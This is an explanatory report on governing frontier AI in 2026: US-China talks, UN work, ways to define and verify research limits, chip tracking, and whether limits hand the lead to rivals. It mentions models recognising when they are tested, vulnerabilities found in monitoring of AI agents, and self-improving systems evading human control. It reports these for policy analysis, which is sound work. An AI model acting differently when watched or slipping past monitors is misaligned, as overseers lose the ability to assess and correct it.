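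Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. But each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. American federal guidance on such reports is still voluntary, and China is still drafting its broader disclosure rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

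American officials have since described more ambitious aims. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He was describing Washington's hopes, not a commitment by Beijing.

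Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his remark that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If both leaders meant that, they went well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

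The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua. As quoted there, he did not mention military decisions. The White House had not published an account of the meeting when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. The claim of a military agreement therefore relies on Bessent's statement, and he did not say how either country would check compliance.

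It is also unclear whether officials have held the exchange due by November, since a conversation between the two presidents is not an exchange between officials. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The incident channel belongs to the second stage of the Scher draft's path, but the two governments have not made the first stage's promise about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They have also announced nothing that would limit a training run.

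### Work at the United Nations

The United Nations has concentrated on sharing knowledge and holding discussions. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to summarise research on AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, companies and others, with the first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it, and its remit excludes military AI. A shared account of the evidence could still help states agree on the conditions that Finke wants them to define.

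In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body thought that states might eventually need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce rules if the risks grew more serious, but it did not recommend an international AI agency at that point.

The American government opposes even the first steps in that direction. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The United States also objected when the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026. Without a new treaty, only the Security Council could impose binding limits on every member state, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

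## Can limits on research be defined and checked?

Licences, waiting periods, bans and treaties all need a clear definition of what they restrict and a way to detect violations. Supporters of limits think both are possible because frontier work takes thousands of scarce chips and people with rare skills, which are hard to hide. Doubters reply that the research to be limited can't be clearly separated from other research, since the same experiment can improve a medical tool or the next frontier model.

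Inspectors are much more likely to find a large training run than the research that led to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs far more chips, which are easier to detect.

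### Four kinds of limit

| Limit on | What it catches | What it misses | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, before they start | Efficient small runs; abilities added later | Developers |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that tests fail to reveal | Developers, government testers, non-profits such as METR |
| Use of AI in AI research | Internal work on a successor | Advances that people make without AI | Developers, with METR checking at Anthropic |
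| Topics of research | New methods that would weaken a compute threshold | Secret small experiments; useful methods from other fields | No established body |

Training compute is a convenient measure for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU's rules and the American reporting order of 2023, since revoked, both relied on numbers that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them. A threshold for a single run also misses later improvements, abilities transferred from another model, and abilities gained by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task.

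### How a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If a model takes C₀ operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an equally capable model will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

operations after *t* years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of *g* that range from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula to a model that takes 10^25 operations today, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The last column shows how long the run would take on 16 H100s at half their top speed. The Scher draft would let people keep a cluster of that size without registering it.

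| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Time on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 days |

At threefold gains, an unregistered cluster would need more than two years to copy today's model, so officials would have time to find it or lower the threshold. At sixfold gains, they would have much less time. At sixtyfold gains, a compute threshold would be almost useless within two years. That rate may not last for two years, but the disagreement over *g* matters more than whether a law sets the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26.

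A fixed threshold can also become too strict. According to Ansari, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years. A threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers many ordinary ones, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 for this reason. A government that wants to supervise only the leading developers should raise its threshold over time, whereas one that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower it.

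Few laws provide for either. The EU's AI Act allows updates but contains no formula for them. According to an unofficial summary on Congress Docket, US Senate bill S. 2938 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a rule with a different definition, which Congress must approve. The threshold could stop being useful before Congress approves a change. Lawmakers could write an automatic yearly reduction into the statute, but they would have to choose a value of *g* in advance.

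### Limits on capability

A limit on measured capability doesn't become outdated this way, because it applies however cheaply the developer trained the model. Its main weakness is that nobody can test a model until it exists, and Scher says the field has no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what goes into its training. A developer may therefore learn that a model exceeds the limit only after building it.

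Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails to design a virus may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that no current method can put a reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

Capability tests are more useful as a warning than as proof of cheating. If a treaty froze both training compute and research into better methods, new models should stop improving. If one company's model suddenly did much better in tests, inspectors would have a reason to look at the company's code and chips. Inspectors can only test models they have access to, so the tests would not expose a wholly secret project.

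### Limits on the use of AI in research

According to Noah Smith's blog, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI (Noahpinion, *Should we pace AI self-improvement*). Such a limit would apply to internal deployment.

The available measurements come mostly from the companies. Anthropic says its engineers now produce on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though that measures only quantity. The company's February 2026 risk report used better evidence: internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. Most readers could not check any of this, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with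 Anthropic.

A legal limit on recursive self-improvement would also have to define it. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and runs the training, would count. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the pipeline, checks the agent's changes and finds that the next model will train in 20% less time. The company can use the saved time to make that model better. AI has then helped build a more capable AI, although most programmers would call the task routine.

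News reports of Amodei's November essay differ on what the term covers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as using powerful new models to develop more advanced successors, which would include the engineer's request. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes it as a process in which AI repeatedly improves its own code, design and training and then builds a successor without human involvement, which would exclude the request.

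A statute could define the activity in at least four ways:

| What happens | No human takes part | A new model helps to improve a later one | AI chooses the experiments | The system modifies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes a bug that an engineer found | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| The agent speeds up the pipeline and an engineer checks the change | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
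| The agent designs and runs 500 experiments, and an engineer approves the best result | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The agent trains a successor unaided | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable |

The "no human" definition covers the case that worries people most, but a company could avoid it by having someone sign off on work that nobody had really examined. "Self-modification" is also a poor criterion, because an agent that trains a successor may leave its own parameters unchanged. S. 2938 includes potential self-modification to get around human control in its definition of superintelligence.

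Amodei's waiting period uses the second definition. That definition is broad, but an inspector can check compliance from records of which model worked on which project and when. In Anthropic's 14-day trial, the wait starts when training ends and applies only to models that raise the highest level of performance. A law could copy both features. The exception for safety and security research applies only once the company has confirmed that internal use of the model is safe.

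Lawmakers could combine two of the definitions. A company would have to wait before using a new model in any way to improve a later one, and it would need permission before letting AI choose the experiments. The engineer in the example could then use last year's model immediately and the newest one after the waiting period.

Another option is to regulate AI's effect on research speed, so that duties begin once AI makes a company's research, say, three times as fast as it would be without AI. Evaluators can attempt such an estimate, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast. The estimate would be a weak basis for a penalty, though, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

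### Limits on research topics

Better training methods make a compute threshold less effective, so some supporters of a halt also want to restrict research into them. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic proposed a way to coordinate a pause, it offered agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Such research would be harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because a better training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can remember.

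Scher leaves open which topics governments should restrict and asks how they could check compliance with the restrictions. Organisations doing lawful work similar to the restricted research could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. American ethics boards already review experiments on people in advance. Registration and review would mostly prevent accidental violations, because someone planning forbidden work would not register it. But they would also make it harder to pass off a deliberate violation as a misunderstanding.

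Reviewers would have to predict what a project might lead to, which is difficult even for the researchers themselves. Software could help by reading a company's code and reporting to inspectors only whether it contains a new training algorithm. Scher considers automated review one of the best methods for known organisations. The inspectors would still need to confirm that the software had seen all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

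### Evaluators inside a company

Evaluators embedded in a company can see how its staff use AI in research, which chip records alone cannot show. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR researchers at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and system access broadly comparable to that of the company's risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

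METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, explains that Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic's two lower tiers of outside assessors get less access, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

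These terms give METR more freedom than it had earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The exception for architecture could still be a problem if a law restricted research topics, since a new architecture might be what the law forbade. METR could see the evidence but might not be able to publish it, so the law would need to let evaluators report privately to a regulator.

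Outsiders have found faults that the companies missed. METR says that before the current arrangement began, one of its researchers spent three weeks testing parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results at OpenAI after a three-week test by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research. These tests covered the defences against misbehaving models and did not check whether either company was hiding research.

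Six people can read only a small part of what a company like Anthropic produces. Anthropic cites large banks as its precedent, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that those banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell prefers the arrangement to nothing but calls it a pilot. METR can also attract attackers. It disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

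The evaluators are also there at Anthropic's invitation. A law could give them a right of entry that the company could not withdraw. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If private firms did the evaluations, the law would also have to settle who paid them. Lorica notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top ratings.

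### Whistleblowers, interviews and inspections

To find secret laboratories, which evaluators at known companies will not find, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, both of which governments could use immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

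Interviews would be practical if there are only tens of thousands of relevant researchers, a number Scher considers reasonable. His estimates range from thousands, if governments count only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if they count all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. An inspector who held two interviews every working day could see about 500 people a year, so 60 inspectors could interview 30,000 researchers annually. Interviewing 20 million engineers annually would take 40,000 inspectors.

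Interviews help only if people tell the truth or contradict one another. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable. Scher thinks better lie detection would make interviews more credible, and that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation.

Inspectors can investigate suspected violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so it is a legal precedent but not evidence that such inspections work. The Scher draft would give inspectors less power, because the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory.

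A ban might have most of its effect before inspections began. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. It also hardly applies to secret government projects, since a government could protect its own researchers from prosecution.

All these methods rely on people doing the research. If AI systems can do it themselves, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but few people who might reveal it. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But officials can monitor only the systems they know about, so finding hidden chips becomes more important.

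### Tracking and metering chips

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ratings below are his, as of April 2026:

| Mechanism | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Usable now | Omit privately owned chips |
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now | Take a lot of staff and cannot be continuous |
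| Chip register | Near term | Needs cooperation along the whole supply chain |
| Location checks by software | Near term | Might be open to deliberate deception |
| Metering built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Off-switches built into chips | Need research and development | Years of design and replacement of old chips |
| Joint approval of training runs by cryptographic key | Speculative | No prototype or agreed way to choose the key holders |

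The usable methods for checking limits build on records that companies already keep. A cloud provider needs to know which chips a customer used, and for how long, to bill them. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In tests, this software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it.

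Software that detects AI training with 95% accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It flags 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five alarms in six are false. Inspectors would need to investigate further before accusing anyone, and even a correct flag would not show whether the training was lawful.

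A register would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. This is feasible for new chips because few factories can make them, but it is harder to find chips that owners have already resold or smuggled.

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

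Metering would count a chip's operations, so a regulator wouldn't have to trust the developer's figure. The H100 already has counters, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and an owner could probably interfere with them. One design for future chips would add 10,000 small security blocks, each with up to 40,000 transistors. The blocks would contain at most 400 million transistors in total, about 0.5% of the number in an H100. Each block would stop working once the chip had used up an allowance, unless an authority renewed the allowance.

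The time this would take is a more serious obstacle than the extra transistors. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the training compute needed for a given ability will fall by a factor of about 420 in five and a half years. Governments would therefore need to update the limit many times before the meters meant to enforce it were in general use.

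Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to withstand every attack. Nuclear inspectors rely largely on making interference evident, and AI chips could work the same way if tampering reliably left a trace. This would be enough to deter a company that feared losing its licence, but a government willing to leave the agreement might not mind if inspectors discovered the tampering.

### The Closing Window

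Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He asks whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development was unacceptably risky. He identifies 15 developments that could prevent this or make it much more costly, and judges how reversible each would be:

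| Group | Examples | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips, more places that can make them, tampering with monitors | Tampering, yes; the rest with difficulty |
| Weaker training thresholds | More efficient methods, training spread over many small sites, failed limits on research | New methods, almost impossible; the rest with difficulty |
| Dangerous models | Training one, releasing it, or releasing one that can survive without people | Almost impossible |
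| Politics | Dependence on AI, lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement, war or a less orderly world | Some easily, others with difficulty |

These developments reinforce one another. More efficient methods make small clusters more dangerous, which makes it more important to find untracked chips. If society depends heavily on AI, politicians will find it harder to support restrictions, and companies will have more money and influence to oppose those restrictions.

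Barnett thinks governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model because training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a developer deleted them all, it could not prove this to a rival government, because nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it cannot cause a catastrophe itself but could speed up the development of one that can.

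There may be no warning when the chance to act has passed. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Barnett therefore recommends five measures that he considers cheap and that would not themselves halt development:

1. Governments find existing stocks of AI chips, enforce export controls and require location checks on new chips. They encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.
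2. They keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of the equipment that factories need.
3. They fund ways to tell training from ordinary use, strong enough to resist a hostile state.
4. They require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and they protect whistleblowers. Audits and resident inspectors could follow.
5. The United States and China exchange information about their data centres and internal AI progress.

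For the last of these, Barnett cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. He doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI unless they came to fear a catastrophe.

His case for acting early is strongest for measures that are useful under almost any policy, such as incident reports and basic records of where chips are, and weaker for costly ones. If nobody can see the point of no return, the same argument supports acting now in every year, and a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend. Steering small buyers to rented chips would leave universities and start-ups dependent on a few large companies for computing power.

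The five remedies also do nothing to slow the discovery of more efficient methods, which makes thresholds go out of date and which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. If efficiency improves about threefold a year, a chip register and better monitoring could keep a later halt possible for several years. If it improves about sixtyfold a year, 16 unregistered chips could reproduce a current 10^25 model in two days by the end of 2028, long before chips with built-in meters would be widespread. Developers know how much compute each of their models used and how well it performed, so the reports Barnett wants could at least show governments which rate is more accurate.

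## Would limits hand the lead to rivals?

Opponents of limits argue that a country makes nobody safer by slowing down while others continue. If it capped its own training runs, it would still have to live with powerful AI, but a rival would have built it, perhaps with less care or for hostile purposes. The country would also lose its influence over how others build AI, because they would no longer need its consent. If AI soon speeds up its own development, the country might never catch up. The same argument applies to a cautious company that leaves the frontier to careless ones.

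Even some supporters of regulation accept much of this. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. President Trump went further after his September summit with Xi Jinping, rejecting closer cooperation on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Common Dreams.

### A two-state example

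This example uses invented numbers to show when racing is the better choice. Two states each decide whether to limit AI development or race. If both race, each gains 5, and the chance of a shared disaster is *p*. If only one races, it gains 10, and the chance of disaster is half as large. If both accept limits, each gains 4 from slower but safer progress. Each state would lose 100 in a disaster.

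| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 4 each | A gets −50*p*; B gets 10 − 50*p* |
| **A races** | A gets 10 − 50*p*; B gets −50*p* | 5 − 100*p* each |

If B races, A gets 5 − 100*p* by racing too and −50*p* by limiting, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.10. If B limits, A gets 10 − 50*p* by racing and 4 by limiting, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.12. So when *p* is below 0.10, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

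But two states that race do worse than two that limit when *p* exceeds 0.01, because 5 − 100*p* is then less than 4. At *p* = 0.05, a race leaves each state with 0 and joint limits would give each 4, yet either could raise its own result from 4 to 7.5 by breaking the limits. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.10 and 0.12, each state does best by doing the opposite of the other. Above 0.12 the dilemma disappears, because each does best to limit whether or not the other races.

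Many arguments about China are therefore partly arguments about *p*. With these payoffs, someone who puts *p* at 0.5% would race even if China offered a treaty. Someone who puts it at 5% would want the treaty but wouldn't slow down without it, and at 20% it makes sense to slow down alone. Governments may also disagree about *p*. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 15%, the first will race and the second will not, so evidence that persuaded only one government would hand the lead to the other.

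The payoffs matter as much as the risk. In the example, falling behind carries no penalty. Suppose the penalty were 20, because the winner would dominate the loser. A state whose rival was racing would then race too until *p* reached 0.50, but a state whose rival kept to limits would still do the same once *p* passed 0.12. Between those values, neither would slow down alone, but each would keep to limits if it were sure the other would too, so reliable verification could end the race. With payoffs like these, a person can think the danger is large and still refuse to stop alone. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams, and he opposes a stop that lets authoritarian states go first.

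Unlike the states in the example, real governments can slow down a little, watch what the other side does and speed up again if it cheats. The two states in the example also start level, whereas the United States is ahead and can lose some time without losing first place. Finally, the example assumes that neither state benefits from the other's progress, but Chinese developers learn a lot from American models.

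### The measured gap

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers this estimate the most thorough. The usual method is to take a Chinese model's results across many tests and find how long ago an American model first did as well. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, and quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, putting it at six to nine.

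Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's writer personally estimates that this adds two months to the lead.

Other measures make the gap look small. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from Chinese state media, put it at around 3%, "the lowest on record". *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a similar figure of 2.7% for March, from Stanford University's AI Index. The 2.7% is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464.

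A percentage of such a score means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Ordinary users might hardly notice that difference, but there could still be a large gap on difficult work. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. He also says the Arena gap was only five points in February 2025, so China Daily's record must come from another measure or be wrong.

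By late November the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of the difference arose because the index's publisher had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months.

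Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models are shorter. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an average of about four months, also from Epoch, and Mozilla estimated three to six months in September. The four-month average is hard to reconcile with the seven-month average for China, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two may cover different periods. Epoch's comparison of two recent models, the Chinese GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gave six to seven months, which is probably the better estimate of the current gap.

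The open-weight gap matters even to people who don't care which country leads. It is roughly how long a government can keep an ability from the public by restricting closed models. After that, anyone with the hardware may be able to download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. For example, if American companies restrict a model that is good at hacking, the owners of vulnerable systems have perhaps four to seven months to fix them.

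### How much delay a lead allows

Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, disputes the policy that many people in Washington draw from this, which is to get further ahead first. If China continues at full speed and the United States moves at a fraction *s* of its present speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

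| Lead | Basis | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Average open-weight gap | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | Average Chinese gap | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | Chinese gap, adjusted for unreleased models | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day waiting period Amodei proposes would delay superintelligence by about four months. That would use up more than half of a seven-month lead, but not all of it. The extra year or two that Amodei would like is longer than the entire lead.

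This calculation assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk's article argues that it does, and compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can train on American models' answers (distillation), buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have shown to work. When American developers slow down, Chinese developers lose some of this help.

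A delay before public release is the clearest example of how limits on American companies could also slow their Chinese rivals. Suppose distillation and similar methods save Chinese developers six months. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. However, the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities, because the companies would keep improving their models internally, and internal deployment has its own dangers.

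American companies are also trying to stop the copying directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skill poorly, because customers still see the code and the sequence of actions, and can check the code by running it. This weakness matters because programming is the skill that most helps a model to improve its successor.

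The companies have some reason to tolerate copying. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic attributes 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers. That is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the about $33 billion it took in over nine months.

### Export controls and stolen weights

American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation wins back 6.5 of those. If every doubling of the ratio *R* between American and Chinese computing power is worth the same amount of time, then

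lead in months = 13 × log₂(*R*)/4,

or about three and a quarter months per doubling. The table extends the institute's figures to some other cases.

| Case | *R* | Lead with distillation | Lead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate | 16 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| US developers give up half their computing power | 8 | 3 months | 10 months |
| Chinese developers lose half of theirs | 32 | 10 months | 16 months |
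| Both | 16 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| US developers give up three-quarters | 4 | None | 6.5 months |

So export controls that halved China's computing power would make up for an American cap that halved America's. This is the main reason some advocates of limits want tighter controls first. The figures are rough because they assume that past returns to computing power continue and that distillation is always worth 6.5 months. Distillation should be worth less if American models improve more slowly.

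There is good evidence that a shortage of advanced chips holds China back. In June testimony to the Senate banking committee, Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Chinese executives have also blamed the shortage. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His statement is stronger evidence than similar claims from American companies that would gain from weaker competitors.

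The controls have large gaps, though. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. This year Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers relabelled some better chips, but the biggest route around the controls was renting chips in foreign data centres. But enforcement can work. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Washington restricted the rentals in November, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips.

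80,000 Hours finds it suspicious that some who warn most loudly about China have also wanted to sell it chips. Sacks said that "every month counts" but pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called China "nanoseconds behind" while arguing for more exports. Their inconsistency doesn't prove the race argument wrong, but a government that allows chip sales to its rival gives up some of the time it could have used to slow down.

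A research lead also matters much less if the rival can steal the result. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. The thief still needs chips to run many copies or train a successor, so export controls limit the damage. In another article, 80,000 Hours calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but offers no evidence. It suggests Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. It also thinks stronger export controls would improve America's position in any treaty negotiations.

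Better security makes it safer for the leader to slow down, but it also makes the lead more valuable. In the two-state example, suppose the state that limits itself can steal the lone racer's model, so that each gains 5. Racing against a limiter is then the better choice only if 5 − 50*p* exceeds 4, which means *p* must be below 0.02. If the racer can guard its weights, its prize returns to 10 and the threshold rises to 0.12.

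This supports Qian's objection to getting ahead before regulating. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many of them give too much weight to China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't make up for its lack of advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. A government could guard against this by deciding in advance how large a lead it needs and what it will do once it has that lead.

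### Pressure on companies

Companies compete on shorter timescales than states. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus, on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, TechCentral.ie reports, the company concedes that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the company will pace its work only if the rest of the industry does too. By his reading, its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this.

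The pressure to keep up with rivals may be strongest just when caution matters most. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that, in an amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic warns it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its safety policy calls for extra precautions at that point.

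Anthropic has also promised to buy large amounts of computing power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and some payments due as late as 2045. Earlier reports gave totals between $417 billion and $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that two of these totals came from different stages of the filing and counted different kinds of contract.

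Not all of this money is firmly committed. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) breaks down the slightly lower total of $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
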